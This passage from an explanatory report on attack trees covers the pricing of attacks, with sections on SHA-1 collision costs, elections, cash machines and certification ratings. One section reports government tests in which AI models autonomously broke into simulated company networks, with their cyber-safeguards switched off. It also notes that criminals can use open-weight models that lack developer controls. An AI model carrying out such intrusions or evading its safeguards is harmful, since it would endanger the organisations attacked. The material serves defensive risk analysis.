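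Jesse Walker, a researcher at Intel, forecast the cost of finding a collision in October 2012, and Schneier published the forecast in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* Walker calculated it in four steps:

1. The best known attack needed 2^60 SHA-1 operations. Each took about 2^14 processor cycles, which makes 2^74 cycles in total.
2. A server with 32 processor cores could run 2^61 cycles a year, so the attack would take 2^13, or 8,192, server-years.
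3. Renting such a server cost about $350 a year. With Walker's rounding, the attack would cost $2.77 million.
4. If computers became twice as fast every 18 months and the rent stayed the same, the cost would fall to a quarter every three years.

Walker gave figures for 2012, 2015, 2018 and 2021. The forecasts for 2017 and 2020 in the following table come from applying his formula to those years.

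| Year | Forecast | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $2.77 million | |
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000–$120,000 |
| 2017 | $275,000 | about $100,000 |
| 2020 | $69,000 | $11,000 |
| 2021 | $43,000 | |

SecurityWeek reported the 2015 range as an estimate after researchers broke the inner layer of SHA-1. The first full collision, in February 2017, confirmed a cost of around $100,000, according to *SHA-1 Hash Collision Demonstrated*, a page by the software vendor Methics. The 2020 figure is a theoretical cost from a paper by Leurent and Peyrin, reported in Vumetric's *Hash snag* (2020).

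In *SHA-1 Collision Found*, Schneier (2017) called the 2012 estimate "pretty accurate". It was within a factor of three that year, which is close for a five-year forecast. But it was too high every time, by a factor of about six to nine in 2015 and about six in 2020. An analyst who relied on it in 2015 would have ruled out an attacker with $150,000, although the attack cost at most $120,000.

Leurent and Peyrin also gave a cost of $45,000 for a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker decides in advance how each of the two files begins. This kind is more useful to a forger and harder to produce than the ordinary collision in Walker's forecast of $43,000 for 2021, so the two figures, though close, are not directly comparable.

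Walker had explained that his forecast might be too high because he considered only ordinary processors, and he expected graphics cards, custom hardware or better mathematics to make the attack cheaper. The researchers who broke the inner layer in 2015 took ten days on a cluster of 64 graphics processors. Trends in computing prices are fairly easy to extrapolate, but attackers can also change their method, and they are likely to do so only if the new one is cheaper.

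This leaf is easier to price than most because the attack was public, nearly all of its cost was computing time, and anyone could look up server prices. If a careful estimate can still be six times too high after three years, an estimate of what a corrupt employee would charge needs a wider margin of error.

### A hardened network for $168

AI has recently changed some of these prices much faster. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended simulated network. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while the next best model completed an average of 16 steps.

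AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberate way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose designers had modelled the threats to it and reviewed its security. On December 1, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

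GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. The simulation had no security team to notice the intruder and respond, and a setup error gave the model more initial access than AISI had intended.

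The $168 is therefore the price of one step in an attack on a real company. The following example is invented. In December 2025, an analyst draws a tree of attacks on a customer database in a well-protected internal network. Breaking through the network's defences requires a team of specialists for $60,000, so the analyst prunes this route for a criminal with $5,000 and modest skills. A year later, the analyst adds an alternative in which the criminal uses an AI model. This alternative is an AND node with four children:

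| Leaf | Cost |
|---|---|
| Obtain a capable model whose safeguards don't stop the attack | unknown |
| Get initial access to the network | unknown |
| Run the model until it reaches the database | $168 |
| Keep the security team from stopping the attack | unknown |

The scenario is within the criminal's budget if the three unknown costs total at most $4,832. The old estimate of $60,000 doesn't apply to this criminal, who no longer needs the specialists. The model also supplies most of the skill, so a separate skill limit may not rule out the attack either. If other goals in the same tree also require getting through the internal network, all of those scenarios may come back into consideration too.

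AISI's test measured only the third leaf, but there is some evidence about the first. Criminals don't need to defeat OpenAI's safeguards if they can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls. In 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyberattacks. AISI later measured a smaller gap, though it warned that open-weight models might not match the most recent jumps as quickly. So an analyst might put a high price on the first leaf today and plan to lower it within the year.

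There is almost no evidence for the fourth leaf. AISI's networks have no active defenders and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so a quiet attack and a very noisy one score the same. Twelve successes also don't justify a success probability of 1, because a method that works 78% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

Holm and Sommestad attributed the low success rate in the earlier experiments with ready-made exploits to novices' inability to adapt the tools. A model that can find its own way through a hardened network can do that adaptation for them. Leaves that an analyst rated as difficult because the attacker would have to modify an exploit are therefore among the first to recheck.

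### How often to review the values

*AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, a Help Net Security article, reports AISI's estimates of how fast this capability is growing. AISI measures the length of a cybersecurity task by how long it takes a human expert, and tracks the longest tasks that models complete on their own with 80% reliability. In November 2025, it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded the trend.

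An analyst can use the growth rate of task length to choose a safety margin, although task length is not a price. Suppose the cost of a step halves every *h* months and the analyst reviews the tree every *T* months. To avoid excluding an attack that becomes affordable before the next review, the analyst should keep every scenario that costs up to 2^(*T*/*h*) times the attacker's budget.

| Cost halves every | Margin for a review every 3 months | Margin for a yearly review |
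|---|---|---|
| 18 months, as Walker assumed for computing | 1.1 times the budget | 1.6 times |
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 5.9 times |

A company that reviews its tree once a year and expects the fastest of these rates should keep attacks that cost up to almost six times what the attacker has, or about $29,000 for an attacker with $5,000. With a margin this large, pruning removes much less. If the company reviewed the technical leaves every three months, it could discard everything above $8,000. It could still review the prices of bribery and burglary yearly, since AI affects them less directly.

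The formula assumes that costs fall smoothly, but Zero Energy is a reason to doubt that, because success there jumped from no attempts with one model to every attempt with a later one. This surprised people who expected gradual progress, including the network's designers. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". The analyst should therefore also review a tree when something relevant happens, such as the release of a much stronger model or of an exploit for software the company uses. This takes little time if the analyst has noted next to each discarded scenario the price at which it would need to be reconsidered.

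Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a response, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day as the Zero Energy results. It wrote that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

### Whether attackers take the cheap route

The rule for OR nodes assumes that attackers choose the cheapest attack available. Allodi, Massacci and colleagues have proposed a similar idea, that attackers are "work-averse" and see no reason to develop a new attack while an old one still works. If most attackers behave like this, they should reuse a few easy methods and ignore most known flaws.

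An earlier study by Allodi and Massacci supports this. According to Holm and Rodhe's summary, it used records of real attacks from the security company Symantec to compare several rules for deciding which flaws to fix first. Fixing flaws with high CVSS scores reduced the risk by about 4%, no better than choosing flaws at random. Fixing flaws with a published demonstration exploit reduced it by up to 45%. The best rule, fixing flaws that appeared in exploit kits (packages of ready-made attacks that criminals sell to each other), reduced it by up to 80%.

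This is what one would expect if attackers prefer cheap routes, because a ready-made attack saves them work. The cause may also run the other way, since sellers of exploit kits presumably choose flaws that their customers want to attack. Either way, an analyst estimating the cost of a step gets better evidence from whether someone sells a working tool for it than from the flaw's severity score.

Nobody had quantified the factors behind attackers' economic decisions, so Allodi (2018) infiltrated a Russian cybercrime market, where he could see the services offered to its members. Such markets are a good source of leaf values because they show what an attacker would pay today. However, the prices apply only to people the sellers accept as customers, and they don't include attacks that a group develops for its own use.

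Reports from 2026 also describe attackers and AI models using familiar methods. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The agency said that AI made attackers faster and more persistent and reduced their costs, largely because attack software was widely available and worked with cheap open models or illegally resold access to others. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security tests over the summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or other credentials.

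The number of known flaws has grown enormously. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand in one month, and large companies now fix hundreds in a single update. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* that in early November experts had not yet seen a matching increase in attacks on such flaws. Work-averse attackers would behave this way, because someone who can still get in with a stolen password has little use for another thousand flaws. It may also be too early to see an increase, and the NCSC expects the number of incidents to rise.

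All of these records leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Suppose attackers carry out 100 crude attacks and 100 careful ones, and defenders notice 90 of the crude attacks but only 10 of the careful ones. The records then contain nine crude attacks for every careful one. Symantec's data probably has this bias, because security software recognises well-known exploit kits more easily than new attacks. Holm and Rodhe ran their own experiment because nobody can reliably tell from records of real attacks which attacks people attempted, how they configured them and which ones succeeded.

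The bias matters most for rich and patient attackers, who have the money and time to be careful. A company that bases its attacker profile on recorded incidents will see many cheap attacks and may conclude that none of its attackers can afford more expensive ones.

That conclusion would be doubtful even if the records were complete. An attacker who broke in with an old exploit for $500 may have had $50,000 and no reason to spend it. If the company closes the cheapest routes, such an attacker can switch to more expensive ones. Data on past attacks can help the company decide which of the remaining scenarios to block first. But to prune a scenario, it needs evidence of how much the attacker could spend, which may be far more than any recorded attack has cost.

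## Reports from elections, cash machines and company practice

Outside an experiment, the same people have to list the attacks, choose the leaf values and decide which attackers to worry about. A few teams have described how they did this for real systems, and researchers have asked companies whether they do it.

### Counting conspirators

In 2005, the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, convened a task force to study how someone might steal an American election. Its members were mostly computer scientists and security experts, including Schneier. The center's *The Machinery of Democracy* (2006) summarises the task force's results for three kinds of voting machine. One records votes only electronically, another also prints a paper record for the voter to check, and the third scans hand-marked ballots.

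The task force spent several months collecting threats, partly at a public workshop organised by the US standards institute, NIST. According to NIST's summary, election officials, security researchers, lawyers and voting-machine vendors submitted analyses. The final catalogue had more than 120 threats in nine categories, from corrupt software to vote buying.

To compare such different threats, the members counted the informed participants each attack would need, meaning people who know enough about it to stop or expose it. Any of them might refuse, make a mistake or go to the police, so an attack that needs three is easier to keep secret than one that needs three hundred.

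The calculation resembles the one for the cost of an AND node. The members broke each attack into its necessary steps and estimated the smallest number of people who could carry out each step. They then worked out how many times the attacker would have to repeat the attack to change the result of an election. They asked election officials whether the steps and numbers were realistic, and corrected those that were not.

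The number of repetitions depends on how close the election is. The task force therefore invented a state, Pennasota, by combining the 2004 presidential results of ten closely contested states. In its election for governor, Tom Jefferson gets 1,769,818 votes and Johnny Adams 1,689,650, so Jefferson leads by 80,168. Every vote an attacker moves from Jefferson to Adams reduces the lead by two, so moving 40,085 votes, about 1.2% of the total, is enough for Adams to win.

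In an example with invented numbers, two corrupt poll workers can switch 200 votes at their polling place, and the attacker has to repeat this at 201 polling places, which takes 402 informed participants. A program that switches votes on machines all over the state might need one person to write it and another to install it. By this measure, the software attack is about two hundred times easier.

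In the task force's real ranking, corrupt software was also the least difficult way to change a close statewide election, for all three kinds of machine. This remained true when the members replaced Pennasota with the actual 2004 results from Florida, New Mexico and Pennsylvania. Machines with wireless parts were especially vulnerable, because someone who knew of a flaw in one could walk into the polling station with a handheld computer and install corrupt software.

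The members then added countermeasures and counted how many people an attacker would need to get round them. Paper records alone achieved little, because nobody would discover a discrepancy without comparing them with the electronic totals. With routine audits of randomly chosen machines, the easiest attacks would need hundreds more informed participants. As well as changing the electronic totals, attackers would have to print false paper records and swap them for the real ones in transit.

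An attacker could try to avoid this problem by making the machine print the wrong vote, since few voters seem to check the printout. If a voter notices and rejects it, the machine prints the correct vote the second time, and the voter may think they pressed the wrong button. This attack needs no additional participants. Officials can still detect it by counting the printouts voters cancelled, because even an audit of 2% would show an unusually large number. But in 2006, only 12 of the 26 states that required paper records also required regular audits.

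One of the summary's conclusions doesn't follow from its figures. Ballot scanners return a ballot if the voter has accidentally skipped a race or chosen two candidates, and a corrupt program could switch this check off. The summary assumes that this would lose 4% of the votes on every scanner, all of them Jefferson's, and puts the loss at about 20,000 votes, too few to change the result. But 4% of Pennasota's 3.46 million votes is about 138,000, so Jefferson would have lost. The conclusion is probably right anyway, because supporters of both candidates make these mistakes. If the lost votes were split between the candidates in the same proportion as the rest, Jefferson's lead would shrink by only about 3,200.

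Counting participants leaves out money and skill. The task force thought that inserting the software would probably be technically and financially challenging, but ranked this attack first because so few people had to know about it. The ranking therefore suits an attacker whose main difficulty is keeping a secret. It is less useful for ruling out a small, loyal group with no money or programming skills.

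The US Election Assistance Commission later commissioned its own risk assessment of voting systems. The resulting draft, the University of South Alabama's *Election Operations Assessment* (2009), presents the threats as trees and comes with a tool for analysing their risk.

### Attackers with a government behind them

Russian interference in the 2016 election tested the Brennan Center's assumptions about attackers. In Illinois, hackers broke into a voter database with personal information on 15 million people and tried to delete and alter records, according to the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. The Department of Homeland Security found no sign that Russia had changed vote totals or removed eligible voters from state lists.

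None of the nine categories in the 2006 study covers voter rolls, because the task force was examining voting machines. The task force also measured every attack by what it would take to change the winner of a statewide election. Someone who only wants people to distrust the result would need to change far fewer than 40,085 votes, and a well-publicized break-in might be enough.

The number of informed participants also limits a foreign intelligence service less than a domestic conspiracy. The service can assign fifty of its own officers to an operation with little risk that one will report it to the American police. A corrupt poll worker or an employee of a voting-machine vendor is a greater risk, because the service has to recruit that person in the United States. An analyst could account for this by counting the attacker's own staff and outsiders separately at each step and setting a limit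 for each group.

Nextgov's *Why it's harder than you think to hack a voting machine* (2017) reports that many officials doubted a foreign government would attack the vote count, because it would take too much effort to make sense. This is pruning by motivation. The computer scientist J. Alex Halderman disagreed, arguing that a national result may depend on a few states or districts, so a hacker could examine all of them and attack the ones with the weakest protection.

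In an attack tree, Halderman's argument amounts to an OR node above the states. An attacker who can choose between ten close states needs only the easiest one, but Pennasota combines all ten, so its figure doesn't show how weak the weakest is. An analyst who prunes the tree using the Pennasota figure may exclude an attacker who could succeed in one of those states.

Halderman acknowledged that there was no evidence of manipulated vote counts in any previous election. This fits the officials' view, but it is weak evidence where machines leave no paper record, because nobody can check their totals. The Brennan Center estimated that about 27.5 million people voted on such machines in 2016, ten years after its task force warned about them, and that up to 16 million would in 2020.

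### A cash machine in a petrol station

In *Using attack-defense trees to analyze threats and countermeasures in an ATM*, Fraile, Ford and colleagues describe how they drew a tree for a cash machine in a petrol station shop. Four people worked on it for six days. One knew the financial industry and supplied the attacks, another checked the tree's quality, and two academics who specialised in attack-defence trees were responsible for its structure.

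The team had trouble finding out what criminals do, because businesses and governments are reluctant to publish data on attacks. The financial specialist instead collected attacks and defences from industry guidelines, police reports and trade publications, and the team sorted them into the categories that well-known crime reports use. Fraud includes card skimming, in which a hidden device copies the customer's card. Physical attacks include explosives and ram raids, in which thieves drive a vehicle into the building. Logical attacks use malicious software or a "black box", a device that the thief connects to the cash machine's electronics.

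This first tree was a useful classification, but it had no AND nodes, so it didn't show which steps an attacker has to combine. The team added these nodes branch by branch. To use a black box, for example, a thief has to get into the shop, deal with the alarm and the cameras, open the machine and connect the device. There are three ways to disable the cameras, three ways to open the machine and two places to connect the device. These choices alone give 18 combinations, and the whole branch contains 900 attack scenarios.

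At least two team members checked that the tree still followed the original categories after every change, and compared the scenarios it produced with a list of the attacks they had meant to include. The comparison can catch a wrong AND node, which might create an impossible attack or leave out a real one. Neither check can reveal an attack missing from both the crime reports and the team's list, and Fraile and colleagues say that criminals constantly invent new ways around the protections.

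The team's longest discussions were about defences. In an attack-defence tree, a defence is assumed to stop the attack it is attached to, but many of the cash machine's defences only limit the damage. A hidden GPS device doesn't prevent a ram raid, though it may help the police find the machine. The team also included insurance as a countermeasure, although it doesn't stop attacks either. Fraile and colleagues suggest marking each defence by type, but warn that this would make the trees harder to work with.

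The warehouse study was mainly about leaf values, while Fraile and colleagues concentrated on building the tree. Adding values to their tree would pose a further problem, because public figures usually cover whole categories of crime, such as the roughly €300 million that fraud involving cash machines cost Europe in 2015. Such figures belong near the top of the tree and can't supply the leaf values that the calculation needs.

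An analyst can't calculate the cost of each leaf from the cost of its category. Suppose a bank learns that a black-box attack has four required steps and costs thieves €2,000 in total, but doesn't know what each step costs. Doubling the cost of opening the machine would raise the total to €2,050 if that step costs €50, but to €3,900 if it costs €1,900. At an OR node, the category's cost is that of the cheapest option, so the analyst knows only that the others cost at least as much.

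### What companies do instead

Four people working for six days on one cash machine is up to 24 days of labour, without any leaf values. Few software teams have that much time. For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 security specialists from seven large organisations, in sectors such as finance, transport and energy. They asked about threat modelling, the general name for examining a system's design for possible attacks.

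STRIDE was the most common method, partly because it is easy to explain. Most teams used its six threat types to prompt discussion and did not necessarily go through every element of the diagram. Some used other methods when needed. Verreydt and colleagues list attack trees among existing approaches, but not among the methods that the interviewees' organisations used.

Some teams had at least the beginnings of attacker profiles, as they discussed which types of adversary were relevant to them, but one interviewee had noticed that many people never talk about whom they are up against. Leaf values were a bigger problem, because teams sometimes ranked the threats they had found but had no clear guidelines for estimating risk. One specialist thought that even with a method for doing so, developers "would still be guessing it".

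The interviews suggest several reasons. Developers know their own system but often lack security expertise, and estimating a risk requires both. The people who deal with break-ins know which attacks criminals use, but they rarely have time to attend the sessions. Documentation is often out of date, so a session may begin with an argument about how the system works. Long sessions bore the participants, and some security departments have too few people to help every team. Software tools could do some of the work, but the interviewees found they required too much detail.

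Many of the specialists also didn't want a stricter procedure. They feared that developers who had to produce threat models would just tick boxes, and several thought the discussion was more valuable than the document. Their view makes sense if the main aim is to teach developers to think about security, but pruning depends on a written record of what the team excluded.

It also depends on somebody revisiting that record as prices change. The specialists agreed that teams should review their threat models regularly, but most teams did the analysis once and rarely updated it.

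Practice may be worse in other organisations, because the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the study and supplied the contacts, most of the interviewees were enthusiasts, and none of the organisations had tried threat modelling and given it up. The interviews, held between August 2022 and February 2023, also predate Amazon's ThreatForest, which could save teams some of the work of drawing attack trees.

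Verreydt and colleagues summarise earlier studies that also found STRIDE and data flow diagrams in use. Jamil and others found, in interviews about computer-controlled physical systems, that security teams did the analysis separately, using information from the developers. This suits attack trees better because specialists can spend days on a tree, but the developers learn less from the analysis.

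Ingoldsby writes that attack trees are widely and increasingly used in aerospace, electric power, defence and intelligence, but he gives no figures. The claim is still plausible alongside the Dutch results, because an organisation that protects a weapon or a power grid has more reason to pay for weeks of analysis than a team that updates an app.

None of these accounts shows that attack trees reduce the number of break-ins. Some of the Dutch interviewees said threat modelling had prevented a specific ransomware attack, but others admitted they couldn't measure its effect, and one called it "an article of faith". Ingoldsby illustrates the difficulty from his own experience. He spent the last night of 1999 at a computer centre in case the change of date caused failures. Nothing went wrong, and he later overheard managers complaining about the money they had spent on preventing failures.

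Comparing companies that use attack trees with companies that don't would not settle the question either, because those that use them probably also spend more on other security measures. The cash-machine study is good evidence that four specialists can build a detailed tree in six days, and the interviews are good evidence of what stops ordinary teams from doing so.

One interviewee suggested a more modest check, comparing the threat model with the results of a penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in. Many of the organisations already pay for such tests. For this check, the testers shouldn't read the model first, although the interviewees said that reading it makes a test easier to prepare. Testers who have read it are likely to look for the attacks it already contains.

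### Whether to model attackers at all

Teams that don't discuss attackers may have a good reason. Shostack recommends that most engineers begin with the software they are building. He argues in his textbook that most people can't work out what attackers would do from even a detailed list of them. Engineers then tend to assume that attackers would behave as the engineers themselves would.

Ingoldsby, by contrast, considers it a glaring problem that many methods look only at the defender's system. He compares two computers with the same hardware and software, one storing the plans for an advanced weapon and the other a local restaurant's pizza recipe. An analyst who examines only the machines will find the same weaknesses in both, even though the first will attract far more capable attackers and its owner has much more to lose.

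These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different stages of the work. Shostack's objection is strongest when people use a profile to think of attacks, since they will overlook whatever they can't imagine that attacker doing. A team can avoid this by listing attacks from a diagram of the system first and applying the profiles afterwards. Ingoldsby's pizza recipe supports using profiles at that second stage, when the owner has to decide how much protection is worth buying.

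Listing the attacks first doesn't remove the danger completely, because the limits in a profile also come from somebody's idea of what the attacker would never do, and engineers can be just as wrong about that.

### Hijackers who wanted to live

Ingoldsby's example is the hijacking of aircraft before September 11, 2001. In 1969 alone, hijackers forced aircraft to fly to Cuba more than 30 times. The passengers and crew were rarely hurt. Airlines concluded that a rational hijacker would not harm the pilots, because his own life depended on them, so they told pilots to comply and fly wherever he demanded.

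Airlines made a similar assumption about bombs. They carried a bag only if the passenger who checked it was also on board, on the theory that a bomber would not blow up a plane he was on. Security staff used metal detectors to look for guns and other large metal objects, but the rules were not meant to stop a small pocketknife or a box cutter.

Ingoldsby thinks these measures were quite effective for about twenty years, and by the 1980s hijackings of American aircraft to Cuba had almost stopped. He also suggests another explanation for the decline, that people who wanted to go to Cuba realised they could take an ordinary flight from Toronto. Either way, the defences were suited to the threat from hijackers of the 1960s.

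The attackers of 2001 were prepared to die and wanted to use the aircraft as weapons. In attack-tree terms, the airlines had built their attacker profile on the assumption that hijackers wanted to survive, which excluded this attack. The wrong profile also made one defence harmful. Complying was the safest response to a hijacker who wanted to go to Havana, but it gave a suicidal hijacker control of the aircraft.

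Ingoldsby attributes the mistake to the goal at the top of the tree. If the goal is "hijack plane to Cuba", the analyst looks for ways to reach the cockpit and has no reason to consider a deliberate crash. With a broader goal, such as creating terror or destroying landmark buildings, hijacking an aircraft becomes one of several means. Without the broader goal, even a correct profile of the attacker would not have been enough.

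Ingoldsby admits that this is an explanation in hindsight. He reconstructs a tree that the airlines might have drawn and does not report that anyone drew it. He also doubts that a better tree would have helped, because airline managers would probably have rejected a security report about geopolitics. He picked the case because the assumption failed, so the case can't show how often such assumptions are wrong.

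Ingoldsby advises, from experience, placing the goal one level higher than management requested. Managers then see the analyst as someone with initiative. If the goal is two or more levels higher, they see a dreamer and ignore the results. The advice is meant to get managers to listen, and he concedes that setting the goal too low makes the analysis more likely to miss the real attack.

The hijacking case also suggests a way to review pruned attacks. The main reason to exclude this attack from a terrorist group's tree would have been the assumption that attackers want to survive. Cost would not have excluded it, because plane tickets and box cutters are cheap. An analyst can note which limits exclude each scenario and re-examine any scenario that only one limit excludes, especially if the damage would be enormous and the limit is an opinion about what nobody would do.

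This requires the analyst to write the limits down. Ingoldsby considers it a strength of attack trees that they make people state their assumptions, which others can then criticise. The Brennan Center's task force, for example, stated that its analysis assumed proper physical security and accounting for the voting machines. A county that keeps its machines in an unlocked room can see from this that the task force's numbers are too high for it.

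## Attack ratings in smart-card and car certification

Laboratories that certify security products, such as bank cards, try to break them but routinely disregard successful attacks that are too difficult. The Common Criteria, the international standard for this work, rate difficulty as attack potential, a points total for the effort needed to develop and carry out an attack.

### Five factors and a pass mark

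The evaluator gives the whole attack points for five factors. These are the values in the current general method of the Common Criteria, which dates from 2022:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for each further month up to six; longer 19 |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
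| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Knowledge of the product is rated restricted if the developer shares it under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical if only a few individuals have it. Opportunity is rated easy if the attacker needs the product for less than a day and needs fewer than ten copies. It is rated difficult if the attacker needs the product for at least a month or needs at least a hundred copies.

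The total determines which of five levels of vulnerability testing the product can pass:

| Points for the easiest successful attack | Attack potential it requires | Highest level the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | none |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 3 |
| 20–24 | High | 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | 5 |

One successful attack is enough to fail a product. If the developer wants a level 5 certificate and the laboratory succeeds with an attack worth 21 points, the product fails.

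### Ten more days in the laboratory

Smart cards have their own points table. In its slides, the evaluation laboratory CESTI LETI says this is because the state of the art changes extremely quickly and powerful attacks are not necessarily costly. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) assigns one set of points for developing the attack and another for repeating it on a second card, and the evaluator adds the two totals. It assumes that a different person repeats the attack, using the first attacker's instructions.

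The following attack is invented. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes, so an attacker can work out a bank card's secret key from precise measurements. An expert develops the attack in 25 days using a document that the manufacturer shares under a non-disclosure agreement. A less skilled person can then repeat it in three days and needs the victim's card for only a few hours.

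| Factor | General table | Smart cards: developing | Smart cards: repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Opportunity, or number of cards | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment (specialised) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 13 | 10 |

The general table gives 18 points, so the card can pass level 3 at most. The smart-card total of 23 gives the same result, because on that scale 21 to 24 points correspond to level 3, 25 to 30 to level 4, and 31 or more to level 5.

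If the expert needs 35 days instead of 25, the general total rises to 21 and the smart-card total to 25. On either scale, the card can now pass level 4.

A fall in equipment prices can reverse this. ENISA rates equipment mainly by purchase price: up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything above that is bespoke. If the price of the measuring equipment falls from €12,000 to €9,000, the smart-card total drops by four points to 21, and the card returns to level 3.

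### What the certificate covers

A level 5 certificate states that the product, used in its intended environment, resists attackers with High attack potential. Evaluators base this on a search of limited length. ENISA expects level 5 testing of a new chip to take about three person-months, and evaluators often estimate how long a complete attack would take instead of carrying it out.

Whether a slow attack is a realistic threat can depend on the product's intended environment. If extracting a card's key takes a week and the bank deactivates lost cards within days, the attack is useless. But ENISA points out that even a year-long attack may be worthwhile if the card contains a key that the whole payment system shares.

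Under the Common Criteria, evaluators do not count attacks that depend on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm, so a SHA-1 collision would not lower a product's rating. They also rate attacks individually, although according to the standard, one flaw may make another easier to exploit, and the combination may deserve a lower rating.

### From attack trees to car standards

Car engineers adopted the Common Criteria points in EVITA, a European research project whose partners included BMW, Bosch and Infineon. In *Security requirements for automotive on-board networks based on dark-side scenarios*, Ruddle, Ward and colleagues (2009) drew attack trees for goals such as making a car brake without reason. They scored the steps near the bottom of each tree on the five factors and converted each total into an attack probability from 1 (hardest) to 5 (easiest).

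One way to make a car brake is to send it a false radio warning that a nearby vehicle is braking and to falsify its GPS position. The false warning scored 8 points, which gives a probability of 5, and falsifying the position scored 11, which gives 4. Both steps are necessary, so Ruddle and colleagues used the lower value, 4. At an OR node, where any one of the steps is enough, they used the highest. They then combined the probability with the severity of the harm and the driver's chance of avoiding an accident. The false warning received a risk level of 7, near the top of their scale.

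Installing malicious software on the car's environment sensors scored 41 points, far beyond High, so EVITA gave it a probability of only 1. Pruning would have removed this attack for almost any attacker. EVITA still gave it a risk level of 4, because unexpected braking could kill people in several vehicles. The project recommended "cutting branches" from the tree, by which it meant adding defences against attacks, starting with the riskiest and easiest.

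ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's 2021 cybersecurity standard, has the same five factors and the same four kinds of harm as EVITA: safety, financial, operational and privacy. A UN regulation requires a risk assessment of the vehicle before a new type can be approved. The standard does not prescribe a single way to rate attacks, but its annex gives three examples, which Breier and Hou (2026) describe in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*. The example based on attack potential takes its points from the Common Criteria, with fewer steps for time. Feasibility is high for attacks with up to 13 points, medium for 14 to 19, low for 20 to 24, and very low for 25 or more.

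If several attacks lead to the same harm, the standard suggests using the most feasible one. The analyst then looks up feasibility and impact in a matrix to get a risk value from 1 to 5. High feasibility with severe impact gives 5, and very low feasibility with major impact gives 1. The manufacturer uses this value to decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce risks with a value of 3 or more.

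The missing steps for time have a large effect. The car table gives 4 points for up to one month and 17 for anything from there to six months. If the invented attack targeted a car's computer, 28 days of work in total would give 18 points and medium feasibility, while 38 days would give 31 points and very low feasibility. With major impact, the extra ten days, which moved the bank card up by one level, would lower the car's risk value from 3 to 1 and could persuade a car maker to do nothing about the attack.

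The other two examples in the annex don't account for how well the manufacturer has protected the part. One is based only on whether the attacker reaches the part over a network, from an adjacent network, through local access or through physical access. The other uses part of the CVSS score. Breier and Hou show that both rate every physical attack as very low. A key shared by a whole fleet and exposed through an open maintenance port gets the same rating as a key in a tested security chip.

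### Whether assessors agree

Even the rating in the Common Criteria's worked example is hard to reproduce. An attacker guesses a four-digit pass number at a terminal. Repeated digits and simple sequences are not allowed, which leaves 5,026 possibilities. At about one guess a minute, the attacker needs 42 hours on average. The total rating in the example is 1 point, but under the table it should be 2, with 1 point for a time between a day and a week and 1 for easy access. An evaluator might instead rate the access as moderate, because it lasts longer than a day, for a total of 5.

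All three totals are below the first threshold, so the disagreement doesn't matter here, but it would near a threshold. Two evaluators who disagree only about whether the 35-day attack on the bank card requires an expert or a proficient person would get 21 and 18 points from the general table, and therefore different levels. In the warehouse study, people rating the same step often differed by one level.

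For smart cards, the developer can challenge the laboratory's rating, and if they can't agree, the certification body decides. This produces one official rating, but it doesn't show that another laboratory would have reached the same one. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), the source of ENISA's text, assumes that the certification bodies will keep the national schemes consistent.

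Complaints about the car standard are more specific. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner and colleagues, 2022) draws on the first months of using it at a car supplier. According to Breier and Hou's summary, the paper found that the ratings were inconsistent and often unrealistic, and that analysts understood the window of opportunity very differently. *WOLVES* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues) proposes estimating the window of opportunity by simulation instead of relying on experts.

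Breier and Hou calculated how much the rating can change for a single attack, in which the attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a car's computer accept unauthorised software.

| Attacker | Points | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| The first person to develop the attack, with unlimited access | 27 | very low |
| A follower who owns the car or a spare part | 11 | high |
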